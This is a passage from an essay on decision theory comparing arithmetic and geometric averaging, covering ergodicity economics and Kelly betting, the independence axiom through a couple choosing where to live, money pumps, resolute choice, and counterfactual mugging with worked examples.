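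Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, ask how a gamble repeats before they evaluate it. Suppose a player starts with 1 dollar, and each toss of a fair coin adds 50 cents or takes 40 cents, however much the player has. Because these changes add up, over a long time the player gains about 5 cents a toss, which matches the expected value. If the tosses instead change wealth by fixed percentages, the changes in the logarithm of wealth add up, so the player should maximize the geometric expectation. More generally, Peters looks for a function of wealth that grows at a steady average rate under the given process, then maximizes its growth.

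This rule can also set the size of a bet. If the player stakes a fraction f of their wealth on the coin each round, the growth factor is √((1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f)), which is largest at f = 1/4. Wealth then typically grows by about 0.6% a round. This is ordinary Kelly betting, justified by its long-run results. Garrabrant's argument from fairness between possible selves was meant to avoid relying on that justification.

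### Why economists disagree

Peters's advice matches that of expected utility theory with a logarithmic utility function when a gamble multiplies wealth, and with a linear one when it adds fixed amounts. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) generalizes this correspondence. Peters thinks his version is better because the function comes from the way wealth changes rather than from the player's psychology.

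Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares growth maximization with expected utility theory for an investor who divides money between a risky fund and a safe one. Let μ be the expected return on the risky fund, σ its volatility and r the safe return. Maximizing growth means putting a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of one's wealth in the risky fund. Under expected utility theory, this fraction is divided by the investor's aversion to risk, γ, so the two agree if γ = 1. With returns of 8% and 2% and a volatility of 20%, maximizing growth means borrowing to invest 150% of one's wealth in the risky fund, while someone with γ = 3 would invest 50%. Toda also finds nothing in Peters's work on how growth maximization applies to someone who earns, spends, saves and retires. His charge of pseudoscience seems too strong, since he grants that the advice about investing is testable. The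 lack of advice about spending is a better objection, because most people want money to use during their lives.

*Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) considers payments of a known size at uncertain times, a case that a utility function of wealth alone is too narrow to cover. Suppose one investment always doubles your money after two years, and another doubles it after either one year or three, with equal probability. If you reinvest each time, both take an average of two years per doubling, so your wealth grows equally fast in the long run. But the average of the second investment's two possible growth rates is higher, and no function of wealth can remove the difference, because the uncertainty is about time. An orthodox agent can still be indifferent between the investments if its utility depends on the date as well as the amount.

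Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the claim that expected utility theory needs parallel universes. The theory ranks probability distributions, and an expected value can guide a single decision even if no one receives that value. They also give an example in which the average growth rate is a bad guide. Someone with 10,000 dollars must choose one of two processes and go through three rounds of it. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. A has the higher average growth rate, but B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving 10 million dollars, so almost everyone would choose B.

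The example relies on the geometric average's extreme sensitivity to values near zero. Over enough rounds, B would almost certainly ruin the player, so a growth rate describes the long run correctly, but three rounds are too few for the long run to matter. Peters and Gell-Mann say their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles, such as a bet by someone who will die right after the toss, which they consider atypical. Garrabrant points out that people who expect the world to end soon can't easily appeal to long-run results.

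Even in the long run, the argument assumes that one should care about what almost always happens. Someone who maximizes expected log wealth will end up ahead of anyone who follows a substantially different strategy, with a probability that approaches one. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, concedes this but still prefers to act on his own tastes for risk. In the coin game, someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth is ahead of someone who stakes everything in about 75% of 20-round games. But staking everything yields an average of about 2.65 times the starting wealth, against 1.28 for staking a quarter. A person who cares about large gains can reasonably give them more weight than winning most of the time. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists advantages of log-optimal betting, including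 the highest median wealth, but warns that it can call for extremely large bets, such as 80% of one's wealth on a coin with a 90% chance of heads.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that people adjust to the way wealth changes. In a Copenhagen experiment that Peters describes, the same people made 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums and 312 between gambles for percentages of their wealth. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that their choices fitted a nearly linear utility function for fixed sums and a nearly logarithmic one for percentages, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues object to the analysis of an early version. The experimenters carried out only ten randomly chosen rounds from each set and capped the final payment at about 560 dollars, so players never received the intermediate sums that the analysis treated as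 outcomes. The percentage gambles were also harder to assess, and people dislike uncertainty they can't assess. Even if the analysis is sound, the experiment can't show that people ought to choose this way.

The forum post *On The Independence Axiom*, which defends Peters, describes growth maximizers as choosing the best plan for their whole future and keeping to it, and calls them updateless about how their wealth develops. But for percentage gambles, the logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term for each round, so a Kelly bettor who forgets the plan after any toss and starts afresh will choose the same stake. Possibilities that failed to happen don't affect that choice, so an updateless agent has no conflict to resolve. This agrees with the earlier result that a geometric average over individual worlds is separable.

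The post also uses growth to explain why people avoid urns with unknown contents. It claims that growth is a concave function of the chance of winning, so that uncertainty about the chance lowers average growth. For a fixed stake f at even odds, however, growth is

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

which is a straight line in p. If an urn's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the average of the two growth rates is exactly the growth rate at 0.6. Knowing the chance would still help the bettor choose a better stake, as the post also says, but that is a reason to look inside the urn and not a reason to avoid betting on it.

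Repetition can even favor the arithmetic average. Suppose Garrabrant's agent wakes up each day in a random one of the five worlds. Hours of play add up over the days, so the deal in which both parts average arithmetically lets it play 40% of the time in the long run, while separate bargains let it play only a third of the time. Unlike an agent that spends its whole life in world 5, it can make up later for the play it misses today.

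### Quantum branches

Parallel universes may actually exist. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Each branch has a weight, called its measure, which plays the role of the result's probability. Peters's complaint that one can't share money with one's copies would still hold, but an agent can care about what happens in other branches without sending anything to them.

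In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant considers an argument that caring about so much leads back to arithmetic averaging. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the logarithm of the number of paperclips in all branches together. Let the other branches hold N paperclips and the agent's own branch x. If x is tiny compared with N,

ln(N + x) ≈ ln N + x/N

so the logarithm is almost a straight line in x. Suppose that N is 100 million, and that the agent can make 100 paperclips for certain or take an even chance of making some larger number or none. If it cared only about the logarithm of the paperclips in its own branch, no prize would be large enough to risk making none. With the other branches included, it accepts the gamble if the prize exceeds 200.0001. An agent that maximized the expected number of paperclips would accept at anything above 200.

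Garrabrant calls this problem "large caring" and gives the same reply he gave the donor who took the rest of a movement's money as fixed. If agents in other branches run similar algorithms, the agent is partly choosing for them too. He also suggests that caring about things one can't control is wasteful, so evolved agents may tend to care about roughly as much as they control.

Control over many branches doesn't by itself restore caution, as Garrabrant acknowledges. Suppose agents in a million similar branches all bet their paperclips on a gamble that multiplies them by 1.5 or 0.6. If each branch flips its own coin, the total across branches almost certainly rises by about 5%, so even an agent that values the logarithm of the total should accept. If one unknown fact determines the result in every branch, such as whether a new machine design works, the total rises by 50% or falls by 40%, and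 that agent should refuse. The decisions are perfectly correlated in both cases, so the right choice depends on whether the outcomes are correlated too.

Garrabrant's last objection is that the argument is circular. The total number of paperclips across branches, weighted by each branch's measure, is already an arithmetic expectation, and taking the logarithm of the total doesn't change how it compares one branch with another. To care geometrically about branches, an agent would have to multiply their values, with the measures as exponents. The contents of other branches would then be a constant factor in the score and wouldn't affect the agent's choices in its own branch, so large caring would no longer lead to arithmetic maximization.

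He also suspects that many people who think they care about such totals are mistaken, because additive quantities are easier to think about. His suspicion is plausible for play but less so for saving worlds, and in his own example the working part adds up its success across worlds. Multiplying across branches also brings back the problem with zeros. If many worlds exist, some branches of very small measure will contain no paperclips whatever the agent does, so all its options tie at zero.

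The existence of branches changes what the playing part gets in return for working all the time in world 5. If only one world exists, it gave up its play for a chance of being in world 1 or 2, but ended up in world 5. If all five exist, its copies in worlds 1 and 2 actually play all the time. Whether that makes up for its loss depends on whether it counts their play as its own, and we can't settle that with physics.

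## Why fairness across worlds conflicts with the independence axiom

In Garrabrant's five-worlds example, the agent plays less in some worlds so that it can play more in others. A married couple makes a similar trade in the story he uses to argue against the independence axiom.

### Alice and Bob

In Garrabrant's formal definition, a geometrically rational agent has a probability distribution P over utility functions and finds lottery M at least as good as lottery L exactly when

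G over U of E over L of U(O) ≤ G over U of E over M of U(O)

Here U is a utility function drawn from P, and O is an outcome drawn from the lottery. Garrabrant offers this definition for one argument and doesn't think it is good enough in general. In his story the agent is a couple, and P can give probability 1/2 to each spouse's utility function.

Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob wants to live in Boston. They mean to buy a house and stay there for the rest of their lives. Bob may also get a job in California, where he could try to save the world. They think he has an 80% chance and will hear next week. If he gets the job, they will move to California, but they have to decide where to go if he doesn't. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

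| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

If California had never been possible, they would choose Boston, because the product of their utilities is 0.25 there and 0.20 in Atlanta. With an 80% chance of California, the two plans compare as follows:

| Where they go without the job | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
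|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.504 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 |

Now Atlanta is the better fallback. Bob already expects to do well, so changing the fallback from Boston to Atlanta lowers his expected utility by only a fifteenth, while it raises Alice's by a fifth.

The independence axiom forbids this reversal, since both plans contain the same 80% chance of California. If the chance of California is q, the product is 0.2 + 0.7q − 0.4q² with Atlanta as the fallback and 0.25 + 0.25q with Boston. Atlanta gives the higher product when q is strictly between 1/8 and 1. So where the couple should live if Bob doesn't get the job depends on how likely he was to get it.

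### The Dutch book

The standard argument against such preferences is that a trader can use a Dutch book to exploit anyone who has them. A Dutch book is a set of trades that someone accepts one at a time and that together guarantee them a loss. Suppose each trade lowers both Alice's and Bob's utility by 0.01.

1. The couple start with the plan to go to California if possible and otherwise to Boston.
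2. For a fee, the trader offers to change the fallback to Atlanta. This raises the product from 0.45 to 0.59 × 0.83, or about 0.49, so they accept.
3. If Bob gets the job, they move to California, and the trader keeps the fee.
4. If he doesn't get it, the trader offers to let them go to Boston after all, for another fee. Considering only the two cities, they compare 0.99 × 0.19 ≈ 0.19 for Atlanta with 0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 0.23 for Boston, and they accept.

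They end up in California or Boston, just as under their original plan, but they have paid one fee or two.

The scheme fails if the couple turn down the last offer, because they have then paid only one fee, for a plan they prefer. Garrabrant thinks they would turn it down, because Bob does so well in the worlds where he gets the job that he can accept a loss in this one. They would pay to go to Boston if California had never been possible, but they still take that possibility into account.

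This behavior is updateless, but unlike counterfactual mugging it involves no predictor. Bob's chance of getting the job doesn't depend on where the couple would otherwise live. Only their standard of fairness connects the two worlds, because a geometric average over people of arithmetic averages over chance is not separable across worlds. Garrabrant also imagines that the couple accept the job without discussing any fallback, and the employer then withdraws the offer. He thinks they might work out which plan they would have made and follow it by moving to Atlanta.

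A couple who expect to change their minds could refuse the first trade, since they would pay a fee and gain nothing. But *Money-Pump Arguments* (Johan Gustafsson, 2022) describes a scheme that works even on people with foresight. Gustafsson defines a money pump as a scheme that makes someone pay for a thing they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which offers were coming.

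Applied to Alice and Bob, his scheme starts with Atlanta as their fallback. The trader asks each of them for 0.01 to go away. If they refuse and Bob doesn't get the job, the trader will offer to exchange Atlanta for Boston for free. They know they would accept, so refusing to pay now amounts to choosing the Boston plan, which scores 0.45. Paying gives them the Atlanta plan minus the fee, which scores about 0.49. They therefore pay, although they could have kept the Atlanta plan without paying by refusing both offers. At these utilities, they would pay up to about 0.038 each to avoid the second offer.

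### Hammond's theorem

The couple get into trouble because they choose the plan that is best overall but later judge their options only by what is still possible. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that anyone who consistently does both must satisfy independence. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain summary, praised by Hammond, of the theorem. The theorem requires that what a person ends up with depend only on which consequences are achievable, not on the order in which choices and chance events occur. It also requires that the person always choose as if the remaining options were the whole problem. Both requirements must hold for every finite sequence of choices and chance events.

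The couple's case shows the proof's main idea. They could choose a fallback plan now, or wait for the news and then choose a city. Either way, they can achieve the same two lotteries, so they must end up with the same one. But if they wait and Bob doesn't get the job, they must choose between Atlanta and Boston as if those had always been the only options. So they must satisfy the independence axiom, meaning that their ranking of the two plans must match their ranking of the two cities, whatever the third outcome is and however likely it was.

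*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the result in terms of regret. Hammond takes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had made the choices that Allais predicted and then decided they were a mistake. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the new price, $2,228.41, seems hardly different. He then realizes that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond proves that a person can avoid predictable mistakes of this kind in every finite decision problem only if their preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence.

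This is persuasive for the radio, but Alice and Bob can reject the comparison. Hammond determines which of two consequences is regrettable by asking which one the person would reject if only those two were available. By that test, Atlanta is a mistake whenever Boston is possible, but the couple think it is a mistake only if they haven't had a good enough chance of California.

### Resolute choice

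Ihor Kendiukhov defends giving up independence in *On The Independence Axiom*, which started a long debate in 2026. He compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before finding that geometry is consistent without it. Hammond's two requirements, keeping to one's plans and judging options only by what is still possible, together imply independence. The first is enough to protect a person from a trader who tries to exploit them, so they can drop the second and violate independence safely.

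The philosopher Edward McClennen had developed this position in a 1990 book and called it resolute choice. A resolute person evaluates the whole sequence of choices and chance events at the start, adopts the best plan and carries it out. A sophisticated person predicts what they will want later and plans around it. If Alice and Bob are resolute, they choose Atlanta as their fallback and go there. If they are sophisticated and nobody offers them any trades, they settle for Boston at the start, because they know they would go there anyway.

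Kendiukhov first wrote that sophisticated choice also protects people from money pumps. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who commented on the essay, replied that it doesn't on the usual definition, because sophisticated people may knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free. The couple who pay the trader to go away are an example. Kendiukhov agreed and added a correction.

Thornley also objected that the essay didn't address Gustafsson's case against resolute choice, which he summarized as a dilemma. When Bob fails to get the job, the couple may still prefer Boston. Going to Atlanta then means acting against their own preference, which seems irrational if that preference takes account of everything they care about. If adopting the plan has instead made them prefer Atlanta, they escape the trader only by giving up the preferences they were supposed to be defending.

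Gustafsson also considers other ways to be resolute. The couple might say that adopting the plan made them unable to go to Boston, but nothing stops them. Or they might care about keeping to their plans for its own sake. He thinks that is irrational too, because merely having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it.

Kendiukhov answered that the dilemma doesn't arise for someone whose preferences always concerned the whole course of events. On this view, the couple rank the Atlanta plan above the Boston plan both before and after the news, by 0.504 to 0.450, so they neither act against their preferences nor change them. This is consistent, but it denies the principle, which Gustafsson relies on throughout, that parts of a decision problem one can no longer reach don't affect which choices are rational. Hammond's theorem can't show whether Kendiukhov or Gustafsson is right about this principle.

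The couple have a better answer to Gustafsson than most resolute people, because there are two of them. Alice was willing to move to California for Bob's sake, and in return they would move to Atlanta if he didn't get the job. That reason still holds after the news. Only Bob would gain from going to Boston, so keeping to the plan doesn't mean rejecting something they both want. It is harder to find such a reason within one person, unless the parts of a person can have claims on each other as spouses do.

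Another commenter noted that any agent who consistently carries out its plans could be called resolute, including one that maximizes expected utility. To make his case, Kendiukhov needed an example in which the plan conflicts with a fresh evaluation. The Alice and Bob example has this conflict. His main example, ergodicity economics, doesn't have it for percentage gambles, because a Kelly bettor who forgets the plan chooses the same stake again.

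*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that traders can't exploit a resolute person. But it argues that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute, because rationality applies to individual actions rather than whole plans.

Safety from traders is also weak evidence that a preference is reasonable. Gustafsson points out that resoluteness would equally protect someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since they could plan to refuse every trade. So even if resolute choice is rational, the couple still need an argument that their idea of fairness is good.

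Resolute people, who follow the plan they would have made earlier, also have to say how much earlier. A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay thought this was a problem outside simple examples, which have no earlier time to consider. Suppose that before Bob applied for his job, Alice had a 75% chance of a job in another city, which would have been as good for each of them as Atlanta. They would have moved there if she had got the job, but she didn't, and Bob then applied for his. If they use the plan that was best before Bob heard back, they go to Atlanta. If they use the plan that was best before Alice heard back, they go to Boston, because the product is about 0.328 with Boston as the final fallback and 0.324 with Atlanta.

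### Describing the outcomes more finely

A commenter on Garrabrant's post argued that the couple don't violate independence if we describe the outcomes properly. We could treat "Atlanta after Bob fails to get the job" as a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was no job". The couple could then have an ordinary utility function that ranks Atlanta above Boston in one case and below it in the other.

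This works as long as the chance of the job is fixed. But the couple choose Boston as their fallback if Bob has a 10% chance of getting the job, and Atlanta if he has an 80% chance. In both cases they use the fallback only if he fails to get the job, so the description of the outcome would also have to include the chance he had. Hammond's framework allows this, because it counts anything that ought to affect a decision as part of the decision's consequences.

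Kendiukhov objects that if we can always add more detail to the outcomes, no behavior can violate independence. To prevent this, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. The axiom can then rule out some behavior again, but we have to decide whether it is rational to care about having had a chance at something that didn't happen, which is what Garrabrant and his critics originally disagreed about.

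Thornley defended the axiom against Allais's example by describing the outcomes in more detail. Getting nothing is more disappointing if one gave up a sure prize to gamble, and getting nothing with that extra disappointment is a different outcome from getting nothing without it. Another commenter suggested a test in which people choose lotteries for someone else's benefit and never learn the result, so that they can't be disappointed. One person who tried it said they would still make Allais's choices for a charity that needed the money, but nobody cited a proper experiment. Disappointment isn't needed to explain Alice and Bob's choice, since they might feel nothing about California and still think that Bob's chance of going there counts in Alice's favor.

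Kendiukhov's own defence of Allais's choices was less successful. He argued that a shared prize can act as a safety net, which makes it reasonable to take more risk with the rest of the lottery. A commenter pointed out that people do the opposite, taking the safe option when the shared tickets pay well and the riskier one when they pay nothing.

Kendiukhov also cited the many theories that relax independence as evidence that the axiom is too strong. Thornley answered that two of them, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should. Kendiukhov replied that what mattered was that descriptive and normative research had converged on the same axiom. This convergence shows where people depart from expected utility, but it gives no reason to think they are right to. Thornley did mention one theory that might give such a reason,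 a version of rank-dependent utility that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as a standard for rational choice.

### Compensation and group preferences

Another reader of Garrabrant's post thought Bob should insure Alice instead. If he doesn't get the job, they would go to Boston, and he would more than make up for her loss. Changing the fallback from Atlanta to Boston raises Bob's expected utility by 0.06 and lowers Alice's by 0.10. Both can gain if Bob can give Alice something that raises her expected utility by more than 0.10 and lowers his by less than 0.06.

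Garrabrant replied that he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for efficient compensation. His argument therefore applies only when people can't easily compensate each other for what they take, though many of the most important decisions in a marriage are like this.

Another reader suggested that the couple should favor whoever has had worse luck, which would mean going to Boston because Bob has just lost the outcome he wanted most. The ex post rule, which takes the geometric average separately in each world, also selects Boston. But under that rule Alice gets nothing in return for Bob's large chance of getting his way, and that chance was Garrabrant's reason for choosing Atlanta.

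Some critics deny that a couple has preferences. One argued that an inefficient rule can be a sensible institution for a group, but that we shouldn't call what it produces "preferences" or use it to reject a theory of individual rationality. They cited Harsanyi's theorem as proof that only a utilitarian rule gives a group real preferences. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be capable of having preferences if the couple isn't. He had used a couple only to make the desire for fairness clearer, and he thinks one person can reasonably want the same fairness among their own different kinds of preferences. Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this because it assumes the group satisfies independence.

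The critic is right, however, that the example doesn't automatically apply to a single person. Alice can complain if Bob breaks their agreement, but it isn't clear that a person's wish to play video games can.

### A sequence of choices that is worse for everyone

Ex ante prioritarianism is the family of views that give priority to people with lower expected well-being. Garrabrant's rule for people belongs to this family. In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2021) argues that such views can prescribe a sequence of choices that lowers everyone's expected well-being.

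For example, after paying the trader to go away, Alice and Bob expect 0.59 and 0.83, although they could have had 0.60 and 0.84 by refusing both offers. This is a serious objection, because respecting unanimous preferences was the main advantage of the ex ante rule over the ex post one.

A couple who choose one plan at the start and keep to it won't miss a plan that is better for both of them. Such a plan would give each of them a higher expected utility, and so a higher product of expected utilities, and they would have chosen it. Without this updatelessness, both can end up with less than they could have had, so Garrabrant's kind of fairness needs updatelessness more than ordinary expected utility theory does.

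### Whether arguments for utility assume updating

In a December 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, Garrabrant concluded more generally that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that after making an observation, one stops caring about the worlds where that observation would have gone differently. He later explained that rational agents may have utility functions but don't need to.

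Hammond's proof fits this description, since it requires people to choose as if the remaining options were the whole problem. Benja Fallenstein's 2012 argument is a harder test. She imagined a perfect reasoner that chooses once among plans covering every situation, so it never has to reconsider. She argued for independence by analogy with evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, the plan should already seem more attractive.

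Kendiukhov accepted this argument for a reasoner outside time but not for someone who makes decisions one after another. A commenter answered that updateless agents also choose as if from outside time, so Kendiukhov couldn't easily cite them against Fallenstein. Alice and Bob's case provides a better reply. If Bob gets the job, the two plans turn out the same, and if he doesn't, Boston seems more attractive than Atlanta. By Fallenstein's principle, the Boston plan should then be more attractive even before they find out. But after the bad news, Boston seems more attractive only to someone who has stopped counting the worlds where Bob gets the job. Fallenstein's argument therefore also assumes what Garrabrant said it would.

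Garrabrant's reason for not updating is that only updateless agents are reflectively stable, meaning that they wouldn't choose to change how they make decisions. Before the news, a couple who expected to update would sign a free contract binding them to Atlanta, because it would raise their score from 0.450 to 0.504. Gustafsson would answer that the original problem didn't include such a contract, and that it might not be free. This seems right about the original problem, but it doesn't explain why the couple should want to keep making decisions in a way that leaves them needing a contract.

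Updateless agents don't have to violate independence, even if they are free to. One commenter in 2026 noted that an agent can choose the policy with the highest expected utility and then follow it. Garrabrant had already said that UDT could use any complete ranking of lotteries. Each policy leads to a lottery over outcomes, and the agent chooses the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. Dai questioned independence in 2009, shortly before writing up UDT, and said the theory came partly from that question.

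Vladimir Nesov, who also took part in the 2009 discussion, agreed that updatelessness removes the usual reason for expected utility but thought this exposed a weakness in updatelessness too. The usual arguments are about whether an agent's decisions in different situations are consistent with each other. An updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of a policy, so there is no other decision for it to be consistent with. One could ask what the agent would have chosen if someone had ruled out most of its policies beforehand, but the agent doesn't face that situation.

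If Alice and Bob ranked their plans alphabetically and always kept to the top one, a trader couldn't get them to abandon it, and they would go to Atlanta as reliably as they do under Garrabrant's rule. Their choice would make no sense, but it would be consistent with updatelessness.

Nesov thought that any decision theory needs some notion of coherence between decisions, though not necessarily expected utility. He considered expected utility no more a mistake than updatelessness, because expected utility involves unjustified updating and updatelessness lacks a concept of coherence. Garrabrant agreed that UDT isn't a natural setting for discussing coherence, and said it was therefore strange to state UDT in terms of expected utility. He still saw no reason to expect rational agents to end up with utility functions.

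## Counterfactual mugging under each way of averaging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced a problem in which an agent's payoff after one coin result depends on what it would do after the other. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You first hear about the game after the coin has landed tails, when you can no longer win the $10,000, and you will never meet Omega again.

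Before the toss, someone who would pay has an expected gain of

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

With advance notice, they could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused Omega, but Nesov rules that out. Of the two best-known decision theories, one judges an act by what it causes and the other by what it is evidence for. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both imply refusing when Omega asks after the toss, although both would have implied agreeing to pay if asked before it.

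People's intuitions depend on how the story is told. According to the site's entry on the problem, also called *Counterfactual Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people say they would pay if Omega often makes such offers in their world. But in that case paying also earns them money later, so their answer is weak evidence about a single encounter.

### Which average, and when

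Suppose you have W dollars. If you are someone who would pay, you end up with W + 10,000 on heads and W − 100 on tails. If you would refuse, you have W either way. An agent that takes the arithmetic expectation over both results pays whatever its wealth, as long as it has the $100. One that takes the geometric expectation pays only if

(W + 10,000)(W − 100) > W²

which simplifies to W > 101.01. Someone with exactly $100 refuses, because paying would leave them with nothing on tails.

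If the agent first updates on tails, each option has only one possible value, so its arithmetic and geometric averages both equal that value. The agent compares W − 100 with W and refuses to pay.

Now suppose Omega offers only $101 on heads. Paying raises the arithmetic expectation by 50 cents, so it is still the better choice under E. Paying is better under G only if (W + 101)(W − 100) > W², which simplifies to W > 10,100. In general, if Omega asks for *a* dollars and offers *b*, paying is better under G only if W exceeds *ab*/(*b* − *a*).

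For someone with $1,000, the scores for paying and refusing are:

| | $10,000 offered | $101 offered |
|---|---|---|
| E over both results | 5,950 against 1,000: pays | 1,000.50 against 1,000: pays |
| G over both results | 3,146 against 1,000: pays | 995 against 1,000: refuses |
| E or G after updating on tails | 900 against 1,000: refuses | 900 against 1,000: refuses |

An agent therefore pays because it doesn't update, and averaging geometrically only makes it more cautious. Refusing to pay leaves the agent with W for certain, which scores W under both averages. Paying never scores higher under the geometric average than under the arithmetic one, so an agent that pays under G would also pay under E.

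An agent could also refuse the $101 offer because it cares less about the world that didn't happen. If it gave that world 90% of the weight of the actual one, it would pay when Omega offered $10,000 but not when Omega offered $101, since 0.9 × 101 is less than 100. A geometric averager with $1,000 makes the same two choices while giving both worlds equal weight. We could tell the two agents apart by giving each $20,000, because the geometric averager would then accept the $101 offer and the other agent would still refuse.

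A side bet would remove the geometric averager's caution. Suppose you bet $5,050 on tails at even odds before the toss. If you would pay Omega, you gain 10,000 − 5,050 = $4,950 on heads and 5,050 − 100 = $4,950 on tails. Because the two results are equal, G favors paying at any level of wealth that lets you place the bet. The bet doesn't help in Nesov's problem, because someone with enough notice to place it could also have signed a contract.

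The caution matters more if Omega keeps coming back. In a 2024 post, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski imagines that Omega returns the next week with the same request, based on the same coin toss. The prior probabilities haven't changed, so an updateless agent that found the first deal attractive seems to have the same reason to accept the second.

Suppose Omega asks for $100 every week and would pay another $10,000 on heads for each week in which the agent would pay on tails. An agent with $1,000 that maximizes E pays for ten weeks and has nothing left. One that maximizes G chooses the number of payments, n, that maximizes

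(1,000 + 10,000n)(1,000 − 100n)

The best whole number of payments is 5, so the agent stops after paying $500. This is close to the Kelly stake for an even chance at odds of 100 to 1, which is 49.5% of one's wealth. To stop there, the agent has to remember that it would have had $51,000 on heads by the fifth payment. If it assumed each week that it had the same starting wealth in both worlds, it would pay nine times.

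### Caring about the other result, with and without a predictor

Omega is essential to this reasoning. Suppose instead that you get $10,000 on heads whatever you would have done on tails, and that on tails a stranger asks you for $100. The geometric scores are now the square roots of

(W + 10,000)(W − 100) and (W + 10,000)W

The first factor is the same whether you pay or refuse, so the geometric average favors refusing at any level of wealth, as does the arithmetic average. Both averages are separable across worlds, so neither by itself gives you a reason to let an unrealized world affect your choice. The reason to pay Omega comes from the link between what you do on tails and what you get on heads.

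Averaging arithmetically over worlds and then geometrically over people does give such a reason, which is why Bob's chance of going to California affected where he and Alice should live if he didn't go. The same thing can happen with money. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 each. If a coin lands heads, Ben receives $1,000 whatever they decide. If it lands tails, they must choose between $100 for Ann and $150 for Ben.

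| What they do on tails | Product of their wealth on tails | Product of their expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for Ann | 200 × 100 = 20,000 | 150 × 600 = 90,000 |
| $150 for Ben | 100 × 250 = 25,000 | 100 × 675 = 67,500 |

They give Ben the $150 if they consider only tails. If they consider both results, they give Ann the $100, because Ben had a good chance of becoming much richer. Nobody predicts anything in this example, and the choice on tails doesn't affect what happens on heads.

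*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) makes a similar distinction. An agent's utility function may depend directly on what happens in other worlds, or the agent may care only about its own world but believe that Omega simulates another one and acts on the result. In counterfactual mugging, the agent on heads wants its counterpart on tails to pay because its own $10,000 depends on that. It need not care about its counterpart for any other reason.

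This second kind of concern depends on how good the predictor is. Suppose that on heads Omega has probability r of correctly predicting what you would have done, whether you would have paid or refused. Under E, paying is better if r is above 50.5%. Under G, for someone with $1,000, r must be above about 52.2%. If r is 50%, paying has no advantage under either average. Ann and Ben's concern for what happens on heads doesn't depend on prediction, but they too must avoid updating on tails to act on it.

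The agent's prior also matters. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If you will meet exactly one of these beings, the arithmetic average favors being disposed to pay Omega when your chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. With the geometric average and a starting wealth of $1,000, the limit is about 32%. Another commenter replied that No-mega is irrelevant because Omega has already appeared in the problem as stated. But an updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on that basis alone, because Omega's appearance is also something it observes. It needs a reason to include Omega's existence in its prior while leaving out the fact that the coin landed tails.

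### Whether paying violates independence

Paying Omega can look like a violation of the independence axiom. If tails were the only outcome that mattered, you would rather keep $100 than pay it. But if we mix each option with a half chance of "Omega's offer on heads", you prefer the mixture that includes paying, even though we seem to have added the same thing to both.

But the added part differs between the options, since it is worth $10,000 if you would pay and nothing if you would refuse. Independence applies only when both options are mixed with the same third lottery, so it doesn't apply here. If you would pay, your final wealth has an even chance of being W + 10,000 or W − 100, and if you would refuse, it is W for certain. Preferring the first option is compatible with all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. An agent that maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth over both results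 also satisfies them, because this is equivalent to having a logarithmic utility function.

*On The Independence Axiom* describes updating as formally the same as the branch-by-branch evaluation that independence requires. But counterfactual mugging shows that an agent can satisfy independence without updating. Such an agent can rank policies by expected money and therefore pay Omega.

### When both results gain

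Many people refuse to pay because the benefit goes entirely to someone who saw the other side of the coin. Chris Leong, in *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a version without this feature, which a LessWrong user called cousin_it discovered independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the other result. Someone who starts with $1,000 has four possible policies:

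| Policy | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | E of final wealth | G of final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 | 10,900 | 10,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 | 5,950 | 3,146 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 5,950 | 3,146 |
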